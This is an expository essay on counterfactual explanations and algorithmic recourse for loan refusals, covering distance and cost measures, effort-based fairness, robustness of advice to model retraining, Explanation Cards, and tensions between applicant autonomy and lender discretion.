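The scorecard gives the same credit for one more year in the job as for $5,000 more income, so the recommendation switches when a lender's distance measure equates a year with $5,000. The first lender's measure equates a year with $10,000 (a spread of $20,000 against a spread of two years), so raising income is the smaller change for the same points. The second lender's measure equates a year with $4,000, so staying longer in the job is the smaller change. Barocas and colleagues give a similar example, in which one lender's scaling equates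 a year of work with $5,000 and a competitor's equates it with $10,000. They call this practice an instance of the framing trap because it sets the scale using only the model's data.

Wachter and colleagues offered the distance as "a sensible first choice" that others should refine for each task, and their own results show how much the choice of distance affects the changes a search returns. One law student in their experiment had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With race restricted to the two recorded values, a search using unscaled squared distance returned a student with a grade average of 5.3, far above the normal range, and an exam score of 28.9. Grades have a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades added little to the distance. When they scaled by the median absolute deviation, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score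 rose to 33.5.

Scaling by spread is therefore much better than no scaling, but how much people differ from one another is a poor guide to how easily one person can change. For example, ages vary widely among borrowers, but nobody can become younger. Wachter and colleagues justify the distance by suggesting that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records. Adding up absolute changes is a reasonable way to model independent recording errors, but that justification doesn't help an applicant who wants advice.

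Barocas and colleagues apply the second assumption to principal reasons too, but it matters less there when the lender has a scorecard. Both official methods compare points, which already put income and employment on one scale. The result still depends on which people the lender compares the applicant with.

### Cost as the measure

Barocas and colleagues propose measuring a change by how much money, effort or time it would take the person. For the applicant above, this replaces the lenders' exchange rates with her own. She should pursue the raise if finding another $5,000 of income would be easier for her than waiting another year, and wait if it would be harder. Someone who expects to stay in her job anyway might consider the four years almost no burden, unless she needs the loan sooner.

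Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that the same change is harder for some people than for others, so no single scale can serve all of a lender's applicants. This undermines one of the attractions of feature-highlighting explanations, that a lender can produce them automatically. Asking applicants how hard each change would be may not solve the problem, because they may be unable to describe everything that constrains them.

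The second difficulty is that a counterfactual meant as advice should point to whatever is easiest to change, while a principal reason may need to point to something hard or impossible to change, such as the age of the 65-year-old borrower whom Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe. Advice could therefore hide such traits, which Barocas and colleagues find especially worrying because the US law that requires the notices is a law against discrimination.

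The second difficulty needs a qualification, because a trait can be impossible to change and still hardly affect the score, in which case it is not a principal reason for the decision. When the purpose is advice, a measure of how hard a change is to make can replace distance, but a lender that wants to justify a refusal still needs a separate measure of how much each feature affected the decision.

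### Finding out what changes cost people

Researchers have mostly used measures they can compute from data. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists three commonly used types of cost function: plain distances, measures of how far a person would move up the population's ranking on a feature, and costs learned from people's comparisons. *RecourseBench* (2026), a system for comparing recourse methods, still measures the cost of advice by average straight-line distance. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions, either computationally or with people.

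The evidence on whether distance predicts what people will do is mixed. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, studied 362 participants and found no correlation between the distance of a recommendation and whether people accepted it. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes and roughly flat after that. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the human evidence more favourably, as showing a moderate correlation between distance and willingness. It also reports that 14 AI models, asked to rate their willingness to carry out loan plans on a scale from 1 to 7, all gave lower ratings to more distant plans, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. But AI models have no jobs or debts for such plans to affect, and the wide range of correlations suggests that the result depends heavily on the model.

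An alternative is to learn each person's costs. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, proposed showing someone two plans at a time and asking which would be easier. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to turn the results of contests into ratings. It gives each feature *i* a strength *β*ᵢ such that

Pr(changing *i* is preferred to changing *j*) = exp(*β*ᵢ) / (exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ))

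The cost of changing a feature is then −*β*ᵢ, so features that people readily agree to change get low costs. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested the idea only in simulation.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested a weighted distance on people. In a pilot, 20 online workers each considered 20 imaginary loan refusals and chose between two ways of getting approved. One had the smaller unweighted distance, and the other had the smaller distance after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the first about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted their choices worse than chance. The participants' comments show why. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, which contradicted the weights. Two others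 disagreed about credit scores, which one ranked as the second easiest feature to change and the other as the hardest.

In the main study, 41 people each attended two interviews of about an hour. The researchers fitted each person's weights to 25 choices from the first interview. In the second, they offered each person 15 pairs of plans in which one had the smaller plain distance and the other was less burdensome by that person's own weights. Participants chose the plan that was less burdensome by their own weights 80% of the time, and only two of the 41 mostly chose the other.

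The interviewers also made a preferred plan gradually more demanding until the participant rejected it or switched to the alternative. People had limits beyond which no weight applied. One said that an income increase of more than 20% would require a new job. The applicant in the running example would need a 50% increase to reach $60,000. By that standard, the first lender has told her to change jobs, which would reset her years of employment and get her refused again.

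These results are good evidence that one set of costs does not fit everyone, but weaker evidence of what people would actually do. The researchers recruited partly through a university's student mailing lists, the loan data were synthetic, and choosing a plan in an interview takes much less effort than carrying it out. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) present a method that learns a person's costs from a handful of questions. They explain that better tests are rare because a researcher would have to create a situation in which someone really feels that a machine has treated her unfairly.

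*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) avoids the questions by searching for a set of options likely to include an easy one for an applicant, without knowing how hard that applicant would find each change. The applicant, who is better placed to judge the difficulty, then compares the options.

Learning what people can't change can also reveal that no good advice exists. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, propose that applicants rule out, rank or score features before the lender generates advice. They simulated applicants who could change at most four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan length. An exhaustive search found a plan that worked and led to a realistic profile for 96% of applicants who could change all four. The share fell to 80% for those who could change three, 54% for two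 and 22% for one. A faster method found plans for 84% of applicants who could change only one feature, but only 26% of its results were realistic.

Ranking features by difficulty was not a safe substitute for ruling some out. Without any preferences, 61% of the plans from the exhaustive search involved the feature that the person found hardest to change. Rankings reduced this only to between 39% and 49%, depending on how sharply the assumed difficulty rose. For people who rank income last because they cannot raise it, a large share of such advice will be useless. Budde and colleagues drew the preferences at random, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real borrowers, but the comparison shows why a lender has to ask which changes are impossible as well as which are hard.

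Even accurate answers go out of date. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) criticises cost functions that stay fixed after a lender starts using them, and notes that how easily someone can change jobs depends on local employers, transport and caring responsibilities. These can all change while the person is following the advice.

### Effort and fairness in mortgage lending

If the effort needed to change a feature differs between people, it may also differ between groups. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, asked whether refused women have to do more than refused men to get approved. They linked two public sources to get data on 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, including each borrower's gender, finances and repayment record. Every borrower in the data had received a loan, so "refused" means that the researchers' model predicted default.

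The model was a logistic regression, for which the least effort has an exact formula when no limit on the changes gets in the way:

effort = (*z*\* − *z*) / √(Σ *b*ⱼ² / *c*ⱼ)

Here *z* is the applicant's score, *z*\* is the score she needs, *b*ⱼ is the model's weight on feature *j*, and *c*ⱼ is how hard that feature is to change. A causal version also accounts for how changing one feature affects other features.

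Fang and colleagues found that refused women were further from approval on average than refused men, even under a model trained to approve women and men at nearly equal rates. The size of this gap varied considerably over five repetitions of the experiment. Women and men in the sample had similar default rates and credit scores, but the women reported lower incomes, averaging $88,000 compared with $131,000 for the men.

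They then retrained the model with a penalty for the difference in average effort between the groups. The table shows the heaviest penalty for the simple measure and the lightest for the causal one. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a borrower who repays than to one who defaults. Risk-adjusted return is revenue minus expected losses, divided by a measure of unexpected losses.

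| Training | Reduction in effort gap | Ranking accuracy | Expected loss per approved loan | Risk-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | 0.724 | $7,251 | 0.115 |
| Simple effort | 60% | 0.722 | $7,131 | 0.103 |
| Causal effort | 91% | 0.669 | $8,770 | 0.037 |

Closing most of the simple gap cost the lender little, but closing nearly all of the causal gap cut its risk-adjusted return by about two thirds, which few lenders would accept voluntarily.

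The denominator in the formula for "effort" is the same for every applicant, so a person's effort is her shortfall in points multiplied by a constant. The result for women therefore means that the model gave refused women lower scores on average. It does not show whether a given raise is harder for a woman to get. Fang and colleagues also standardise the features on the training data, and in the main comparison they assign the same difficulty to every feature that counts as directly changeable. This brings back the scaling that Barocas and colleagues criticised.

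In one illustration, Fang and colleagues drew up five plans for a refused applicant who earned $92,000. The plans had almost identical effort scores, between 0.1586 and 0.1602, but one required about $7,000 more income and another required $99,000 more, which would have more than doubled the applicant's earnings. All five also required finding another person to share the loan. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether applicants find such plans fairer, though their method allows a lender or an applicant to set different weights. Budde and colleagues' simulation suggests that setting different weights could matter for fairness. When they made race affect only which features people could change, they found differences in effort between racial groups that an analysis applying the same limits to everyone would have missed.

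### Effects on the rest of a person's life

A change that is easy to make can still be a bad idea. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who is thinking of applying for a new job because it has better health insurance. A lender refuses him credit and tells him to increase his length of employment. If he follows this advice by staying in his current job, he misses out on the better insurance. The lender's model has no feature for health insurance, so measuring how large or difficult a change is from the model's features alone would not reveal the conflict.

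Other changes bring benefits that the lender doesn't count. The second lender's nearest counterfactual was four more years in the job, but a raise of $20,000 would also pay for better housing or a pension. The applicant may want the raise mainly for reasons other than the loan. A lender that ranks changes by difficulty alone would rank the raise too low for her.

Some commentators propose a rule that an explanation should never recommend earning less. Barocas and colleagues doubt that a real credit model would learn to favor lower incomes or be allowed to do so, although the model that Cheon and colleagues trained on public credit data did learn this for some borrowers. The examples that Barocas and colleagues give are harder to exclude by rule, because whether staying in a job is good advice depends on the person.

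People's other goals also explain why undisclosed features do harm. Other parts of an applicant's life change while she works on the one thing the lender mentioned. Suppose the first lender tells her only that she needs an income of $60,000. Within a few months she gets the raise without changing employer, but she also needs dental treatment and pays for it by credit card, which takes her utilisation from 30% to 45%. Her score is 120 + 10 − 45 = 85, and the lender refuses her again. If she had known that utilisation counted, she might have paid in instalments or postponed the treatment until she had cleared the card. A list of things to improve would not have warned her, because she didn't need to lower her utilisation, only to keep it from rising.

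### Whether applicants can weigh these effects themselves

One could reply that the lender should describe its model accurately and let applicants decide what to do. On this view, adults constantly trade money against health, time and family, and a lender that tried to do this for them would have to collect a lot of private information and would probably still get it wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people can do this. Some of Choudhury and colleagues' participants chose a plan for its long-term benefits, for instance because a better credit score would also help them later, although nobody had asked them to consider anything beyond the loan. But they were choosing between two complete plans, whereas an applicant who receives a single counterfactual has nothing to compare it with.

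To weigh the job with better insurance, the applicant in the running example has to know how it would affect her access to credit. If she stays where she is at $40,000, she will reach 100 points in four years. If she takes the new job at the same salary, her years in the job return to zero and she will reach 100 points in five years. She may well accept that one-year delay for the insurance. If the new job pays $45,000, there is no delay. But if the second lender has told an applicant only that she needs five years in her present job, she would reasonably conclude that leaving would ruin her chances.

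The objection is right about who should do the weighing, but it requires the lender to disclose more than feature-highlighting explanations usually contain. For this applicant, an adequate letter might read: "We would approve you with an income of $60,000, or with five years in your present job, if nothing else changed. We also count how much of your available credit you use. If you change jobs, your years start again from zero, and you would need another $5,000 of income to make up for each year you lose." She could combine this with what she knows about her health, her employer and her savings, and the lender would not need to ask about any of them.

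Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. An applicant who knew that the second lender had picked employment by comparing spreads among its customers would realise that nobody had judged employment the easiest route for her. She would still not know the other routes, so the disclosure would help mainly by giving her a reason to ask for them.

The fuller letter works because the scorecard has only three features. If the lender added that each percentage point of utilisation is worth $500 of income, the applicant could reconstruct the entire decision rule. With hundreds of features, a letter listing everything that must stay the same would be so long that nobody would read it. The lender could instead warn applicants about common events that affect several features at once, such as changing jobs, moving house or opening a new card. It would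 need to know which events are common among its applicants and how each one affects a score, but not which ones a particular applicant is planning.

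## Models that change, reverse direction or offer more than two outcomes

Even a letter that warns the applicant about changing jobs describes only the model that refused her. The fourth assumption Barocas and colleagues list is that this model stays the same while she acts on the letter, that moving towards the target never harms her, and that the lender can only say yes or no.

### Why lenders retrain

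Lenders routinely retrain credit models because a recession or a change in how people borrow makes old records less useful for predicting who will repay. They may also retrain for reasons unrelated to borrowers, such as ordinary maintenance or a better training method.

Advice can itself make retraining necessary if enough people follow it. If thousands of applicants lower their credit utilisation by opening a card they never use, low utilisation is no longer a sign of little debt. The retrained model gives fewer points for it, and some of the people who followed the advice are rejected again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* calls advice performatively valid if people who act on it still get the outcome they wanted from the best model the lender could train afterwards.

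Retraining can change the advice even if borrowers and the economy stay the same. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) names three sources of variation: a different sample of the data, a different random seed (the starting point for the random choices made in training), and different hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes in advance). Usually, several models fit the same records almost equally well, and researchers call this group the Rashomon set.

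Two scorecards from such a set can lead to different advice for the same applicant. Suppose that, in the lender's records, people with higher incomes have usually been in their jobs longer, so the data cannot determine how many points each should earn. After retraining, the scorecard gives one point per $1,000 of income and 20 per year in the job, keeps the deduction for utilisation and the pass mark of 100, and predicts repayment as well as before. The applicant with $40,000, one year and 30% utilisation now scores 40 + 20 − 30 = 30. The lender would still refuse her, but the nearest counterfactual is now three and a half more years in her job, at a distance of 1.75, compared with 3.5 for reaching 100 through income alone. If she has meanwhile raised her income to $60,000, following the advice based on the old scorecard, she scores 50 and is still refused.

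### How often advice fails after retraining

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) was the first study of how model updates affect recourse, and it proved that advice that takes less effort to follow is more likely to fail later. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) reports that Ferrario and Loi had earlier named such failures "unfortunate counterfactual events".

The best recent measurements are in Kostrzewa and Zięba's *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026). They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for people the networks had classed unfavourably. They then built 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, and checked whether the counterfactuals still worked. The changes included a new random seed, resampled data, deleted or added records and a different architecture.

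When the network changed, counterfactuals from a search like Wachter and colleagues' remained valid 52% of the time on HELOC, the home equity loan dataset, and between 59% and 68% of the time on the other three datasets. Averaged over the four datasets, retraining on resampled data changed only 4.9% of decisions about people in the test data, and a new random seed changed 4.6%. The counterfactuals failed far more often because the search stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, which leaves them almost on it. If retraining is as likely to move the boundary one way as the other, they have about an even chance of ending up on the wrong side.

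Methods designed to withstand model changes do much better. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* proposed the first of them, ROAR, which looks for a change that still works under the worst model shift within a set range. The table gives results on HELOC for ROAR and some of its successors. The last column uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues proposed, averaged over the 20 features.

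| Method | How it prepares for a new model | Requests that got lasting advice | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counterfactual search | No preparation | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| ROAR | Assumes the worst shift in a simple approximation of the model | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | Tries random small changes to the network's weights | 93.8% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | Tries 32 retrained networks | 97.7% | 0.920 |
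| RobX | Moves towards a real case that the model approves by a safe margin | 100.0% | 0.959 |

The most durable advice asks for changes about twice as large as the plain search does. APΔS asked for smaller changes that still lasted, but on a breast cancer dataset only 11% of its counterfactuals survived a new random seed. Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the kind of model change. Their eight kinds all draw on the same population, so none of them simulates a recession or thousands of borrowers following the same advice. Failure rates after a real shock could be higher.

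### Who should carry the risk

A robust method protects the applicant by asking her to change more. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue that robust advice has another drawback. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, advice becomes more durable only as it moves people towards profiles where favourable outcomes dominate the training data, which tend to be the profiles of the majority. In hiring, for example, robust advice would favour a formal degree over self-teaching. In most settings across 36 public datasets, they found that more durable advice went with a larger gap between groups in "social burden", which is a group's refusal rate multiplied by the average size of the change asked of those refused.

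They propose that the lender share the work. When it updates its model, it can train several equally good candidates and use the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If advice has probability *p* of surviving under a randomly chosen candidate, the probability that at least one of *k* candidates honours it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 0.5, three candidate models raise the chance from 50% to 87.5%, and ten raise it to 99.9%. But the formula covers one person, and the lender must use the same model for everybody. If twenty people each had an independent 50% chance, the probability that any of ten candidates would keep the advice valid for all twenty is about one in 100,000. In their experiments, Ganesh and colleagues therefore picked the candidate that kept the most advice valid. Choosing among ten models helped most where about half the advice would otherwise have remained valid, and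 hardly at all where nearly all or nearly none would have. Advice that remains valid because one lender chose its model carefully may also fail at another lender, whereas robust advice is more likely to work at both.

A lender could instead promise to honour the counterfactual whatever its new model predicts. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues believe the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. But Wachter and colleagues make a milder suggestion. They write that a firm "could contractually agree" to give the preferred outcome if the person meets the terms within a set period, or that a model might be "artificially frozen" for her, so that the firm judges her next application by the model that refused her.

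The two arrangements protect different applicants. A promise about $60,000 covers only an applicant who reaches that income with nothing else changed. If she instead stays in her job for two years and gets a raise to $50,000, she has not met the terms of the letter, but a frozen model would approve her because she has 100 points on the old scorecard. The frozen model would refuse her if she took a new job at $60,000, while a loosely worded promise might cover her.

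The lender bears the cost of a promise at first. For the cautious lender, a default costs nine times the profit *G* on a good loan, so it approves only people whose chance of repayment is above 90%. If the new model rates a promised borrower at 85%, honouring the letter has an expected cost of 0.15 × 9*G* − 0.85*G* = 0.5*G*. If a recession has lowered her chance to 70%, the cost is 2*G*. A recession would affect many borrowers at once, so the lender would have to honour its most expensive promises at the same time. It would probably protect itself by charging everyone more or by demanding a larger change in the letter, which would shift part of the burden back to applicants. The borrower shares the risk too, because she is more likely to default if the new estimate is right. A promise also treats people unequally, since the lender would refuse a newcomer with the same profile and no letter.

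These objections are stronger against an open-ended promise than a short one. The lender decides when to retrain and knows how much its models vary, while the applicant can do nothing about either, so it is reasonable to hold the lender responsible for changes caused by a new random seed, which have nothing to do with her. A promise that lasted a year and lapsed if her chance of repaying fell below a stated level would do this without obliging the lender to make loans it expects to go bad. If the lender also considered its outstanding promises when choosing its next model, it would have fewer to honour at a loss.

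### Falling short and overshooting

An applicant can also lose points while progressing toward a better score, even if the model doesn't change. On the old scorecard that Winnie Taylor recorded, an applicant who had been at her address for a year could get a better score by staying until seven and a half years, but she would have lost three points if she reapplied after one more year.

Changing a feature too much can be just as harmful. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to favour people with two to four years in their present job over people with five or more. Suppose the lender gives 10 points for less than two years, 50 for two years up to five, and 5 for five or more. The applicant who earns $40,000 and uses 30% of her credit scores 60 now and would score 80 + 50 − 30 = 100 after three years in the job. If she waits for five years to be safe, she scores 55. She could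 not learn this from a notice that cites only "length of employment". The direction of a feature's effect can also depend on another feature, as when more debt counts against people until their income passes a certain level.

Such reversals matter because people rarely control a feature exactly. Employers choose the size of a raise, and savings grow gradually. The reversals also occur in practice. Cheon and colleagues' models, trained on public credit data, included cases where a higher income only hurt the applicant.

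A lender can rule out these reversals by imposing monotonic constraints in training. The score then cannot fall when a constrained feature moves in the favourable direction and everything else stays fixed. Gradient-boosting software can enforce this by rejecting any split in a tree that would break the rule. An applicant who falls short of her target may have wasted her effort, but her score will not drop, and one who overshoots is still approved. The guarantee does not cover a new job that raises her income and resets her years of employment, because the two features move in opposite directions. It also does not cover the next model unless the lender constrains that one too.

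The constraint reduces accuracy when the real pattern changes direction. Suppose that 96% of borrowers with two to four years in the job repay, but only 80% of those with five or more, and that the groups are equally large. The most accurate model that never scores longer employment lower would give both groups 88%. A lender with a threshold of 90% would then refuse both groups, even though 96% of the first would repay. But if the dip was an accident of the training data, removing it won't make predictions about new applicants worse and may improve them. The lender also has to decide beforehand which direction is favourable, which is easy for missed payments and harder for length of residence.

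### Loans at more than one price

Most counterfactuals explain a choice between approval and refusal, but lenders also set interest rates. Barocas and colleagues describe a careful borrower who will accept only a low rate. She learns from a counterfactual that a higher income would get her a loan, but not that the loan would be expensive. She may conclude that no better rate exists, and Barocas and colleagues argue that she may have no way to work out from this advice how to qualify for one.

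How serious this is depends on how the lender sets its prices. Suppose the lender in the running example keeps its original scorecard and offers a cheaper loan at 130 points. The applicant has 60 points, so she needs 40 more for the ordinary loan and 70 more for the cheaper one, which means raising her income by $20,000 or $35,000. Income gives her the most points per unit of distance at either target, so the advice for the two loans differs only in the amount. The letter would need one more sentence to tell her that the cheaper loan exists and requires an income of $75,000. Wachter and colleagues' definition already allows for this, because it lets the target be any score.

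The objection has force when the price follows another rule:

| What the cheaper loan requires | Nearest way to get it |
|---|---|
| 130 points | An income of $75,000 |
| 130 points and utilisation of no more than 10% | An income of $65,000 and utilisation of 10% |
| 130 points, with income above $65,000 earning nothing extra | An income of $65,000 and three years in the job |

Under either of the last two rules, an applicant who kept raising only her income would never get the cheaper loan. The same can happen if she cannot raise her income beyond $60,000, or if the lender prices loans with a separate model, such as one that predicts how much the lender would lose after a default. In these cases the lender has to run a separate search for each rate and choose which rate to explain, and it may prefer the most profitable one.

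### Stating how far an explanation holds

The applicant could cope with most of these problems if she could learn from the letter where the advice stops working. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider of an explanation should include this information. An Explanation Card supplements an ordinary explanation with a plain statement of what the reader may and may not conclude from it.

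In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that people like her get the same advice. Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into definitions. Let *f* be the score, *t* the threshold, *x* the applicant and *x′* the counterfactual.

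- **Monotonicity in feature *j*:** for every profile *z* in a set of approved profiles that includes *x′*, *f*(*z* + *λe*ⱼ) ≥ *t* for all *λ* ≥ 0. Here *e*ⱼ is one unit of feature *j*, so any further increase in that feature keeps the approval.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** there are lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* on the features, with *l* < *x′* < *u*, such that *f*(*z*) ≥ *t* for every *z* between them. The counterfactual lies inside a box of approved profiles.
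- **Stability around the input:** there are limits with *l* < *x* < *u* such that *f*(*z*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*z* + (*x′* − *x*)) for every *z* between them. Everyone in a box around the applicant fails now and would pass after making the same change.

The advice to earn $60,000, the nearest point, satisfies only the first of the three definitions. It puts the applicant at exactly 100 points, so every box around that profile contains people with slightly less income whom the lender refuses. Earning $65,000 would give her 110 points, a margin that makes the advice stable. The lender could tell her that this advice holds as long as she earns more than $62,500, has been in her job for more than nine months and uses less than 32.5% of her credit, because even someone at all three limits has 125 + 7.5 − 32.5 = 100 points.

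The card for a loan refusal uses a decision tree that Günther and colleagues trained on the South German Credit data. It tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutsche Marks. The advice holds as long as the savings are above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card adds that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved, are refused for the same reason and get the same advice. The warning about checking accounts is useful because few people would guess that opening one could undo their progress. A companion card about predicted income recommends a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week, but its advice is only assured for people whose education does not go beyond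 a master's.

The boxes are easy to find in a decision tree, because each branch on the way to a decision sets an upper or lower limit on one feature, and together these limits form the box around the counterfactual. For the box around the applicant, the method shifts the counterfactual's box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own box. Günther and colleagues show no such card for a random forest, whose boundary can be so irregular that the boxes are tiny. They regard it as one of a card's purposes that it may show that an explanation is useless. The boxes also describe only the present model, so a card protects the applicant against changes in her own life but not against retraining.

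### When an explanation is informative

The case for cards rests on a theory from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask whether an explanation tells its reader anything about the model beyond the decision itself. Start with all the models the lender might plausibly be using. Let *F*-predict be those that give this applicant the same prediction, and *F*-explain those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

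Rad(*F*-explain) < Rad(*F*-predict)

Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a collection can match random labels on randomly drawn data. A lower value means that the explanation has made the collection less flexible, rather than only removing one or two models from it.

By this standard, a bare counterfactual is uninformative if the lender might be using any continuous function. Such a function can pass through any finite number of points, so learning that it approves one more profile, *x′*, places no limit on its decisions for the other profiles in a sample. Günther and colleagues prove in the paper on cards that adding monotonicity at *x′* alone does not help, because it fixes the decision only along a single line, and randomly drawn people have zero probability of lying exactly on that line. Either kind of stability is enough to make a counterfactual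 informative, because it fixes the decision throughout a box, which has volume and so can contain some of those people.

The result about monotonicity concerns one feature at one point. If a lender made its model monotonic in every feature and said so, the applicant would learn much more, because approval at *x′* would then imply approval for everyone at least as well placed on every feature. The points that meet this condition also form a region with volume. Limits on how fast the score can change have a similar effect.

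The term "uninformative" is rather strong, since the advice may still get someone a loan. If the applicant can reach *x′* exactly and the model doesn't change, the counterfactual is true and she can use it. But the theory shows that she can infer nothing about the neighbouring profiles, where she is more likely to end up. The theory's standard for informative advice is also low, because a box of any size meets it, even one too small for anyone to hit on purpose. A card therefore has to give the limits of the box.

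Nobody has yet shown that lay readers understand the cards. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, both on what people naturally read into explanations and on whether cards prevent mistakes. They cite earlier research in which people found counterfactuals given as ranges easier to understand than single points, which is encouraging for one part of the design. But a reader of the loan card also has to keep track of two conditions that must hold, two facts that don't matter and several that might, so an applicant could remember the 100 marks and forget the checking account.

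## Autonomy, discretion and disclosure

A lender can improve its refusal letters by learning more about its applicants, choosing more carefully which true things to tell them, or telling them more. Barocas and colleagues argue that each remedy creates a new problem, because a lender that explains a decision without disclosing its model must always withhold something. They call the resulting tensions unavoidable.

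### The autonomy paradox

Their argument about autonomy can be set out in steps:

1. An explanation that names a few features leaves out the rest, so the decision maker has to choose which to name.
2. The choice respects the decision subject's autonomy only if the named features suit what she can do and what she wants.
3. Whether they suit her depends on facts the model does not contain, such as her health, her family and her plans.
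4. The decision maker must therefore guess these facts or find them out.
5. If it guesses, it decides for her what would be good for her, which is paternalism.
6. If it finds them out, it intrudes on her privacy, and privacy is part of autonomy.
7. Either way, it interferes with her autonomy in order to serve it.

To explain the loss of privacy, Barocas and colleagues use the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. Each social setting has norms about which flows are acceptable, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy. For example, a patient can tell her doctor that she is depressed without losing her privacy, but the doctor would violate it by telling the patient's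 bank.

By this standard, a lender that searches applicants' social media does wrong even if the posts are public, because people wrote them for their friends, not for a credit assessment. The harm also goes beyond the applicant, because if lenders judged people by their public friendships, people would hide or change those friendships to protect their credit.

Contextual integrity is a weaker objection to asking the applicant directly. Suppose she tells the lender that she cannot work longer hours because she looks after her father, and asks for another way to qualify. She has chosen to share this fact for one purpose, and the lender breaks those terms if it also uses the fact to set her interest rate. It could keep its advice and its scoring in separate systems and delete her answers afterwards, though she would have to trust it to do so.

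The lender also needs to know less than the argument suggests. To search for another route, it only has to know that she can't work longer hours, not why. It is not allowed to ask about some of the possible reasons. Regulation B forbids lenders to ask whether an applicant plans to have children, although such plans could affect her hours and how long she stays in a job.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raise a further difficulty for their own argument. Someone who found the complete model overwhelming might prefer tailored advice, even if she had to reveal a lot to get it. People who hire a lawyer hand over private information, let the lawyer make important decisions and often receive answers they cannot understand, yet hardly anyone would say they have lost their autonomy. Unlike a lender, however, a lawyer must act in the client's interest. They conclude that whether people keep their autonomy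 may depend more on the decision maker's power and the constraints on it than on the quality of the explanation.

The cases also differ because a client chooses her lawyer and can dismiss him, and he does not work for the other side. A refused applicant gets her explanation from the firm that refused her and has no say in who gives it. But the comparison shows that sharing information does not always mean losing autonomy, so the sixth step of the argument is true only of some decision makers.

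The lender could avoid both guessing and asking by sending a list of options. It could tell the applicant in the running example that either an income of $60,000 or five years in her job would be enough, and she could choose without revealing anything. With many features, though, the list would be too long. If 40 features can change, there are 40 ways to change one of them, 780 ways to change two and 9,880 ways to change three. Even if only a small share of these would get her approved, the lender still has to decide which ones to show her, which takes some guessing.

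The paradox is therefore serious for a lender that wants to send each person one tailored instruction without consulting her. It is much less serious if she can state her limits and choose among several routes, but then the lender has to tell her more about the model.

### The power to choose

The second tension concerns the lender's motives. Even a lender that knew everything about the applicant might not use the knowledge for her benefit:

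1. A partial explanation requires someone to choose its contents, and the decision maker does the choosing.
2. Neither the law nor the technical methods settle which features to consider, what each change costs a person, how features depend on one another or which outcome to aim for.
3. Several true explanations are therefore available, and they would lead the decision subject to act differently.
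4. Some of those actions benefit the decision maker more than others.
5. A duty to explain therefore gives the decision maker a new way to pursue its own interests.

Barocas and colleagues use the choice of interest rate as their main example. A lender could let the applicant pick the rate she wants to qualify for, or it could pick the rate itself, based on what it thinks is right for her or what earns it the most.

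Suppose the lender offers a one-year loan of $10,000 at 18% interest to applicants with 100 points and at 10% to those with 130. The lender pays 4% to borrow the money and expects to lose 5% of the loan to defaults at the higher rate and 3% at the lower one.

| | Loan at 18% | Loan at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Income she needs, with nothing else changed | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Interest she pays | $1,800 | $1,000 |
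| Lender's cost of money | $400 | $400 |
| Expected losses from default | $500 | $300 |
| Lender's expected profit | $900 | $300 |

A letter that mentions only the income of $60,000 is true, but the lender earns three times as much if she applies as soon as she reaches that figure. She might have preferred to wait and save $800. The lender could also steer her towards its other products. If the model gave points for holding savings at the same bank, the lender could advise her to move her savings there even though a different change would be easier for her.

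The fourth step does not hold for every choice. A lender makes no money from an applicant it keeps refusing, so it has some reason to give her advice that works. Their interests diverge over the price of the loan, and diverge further when she may have grounds for a complaint.

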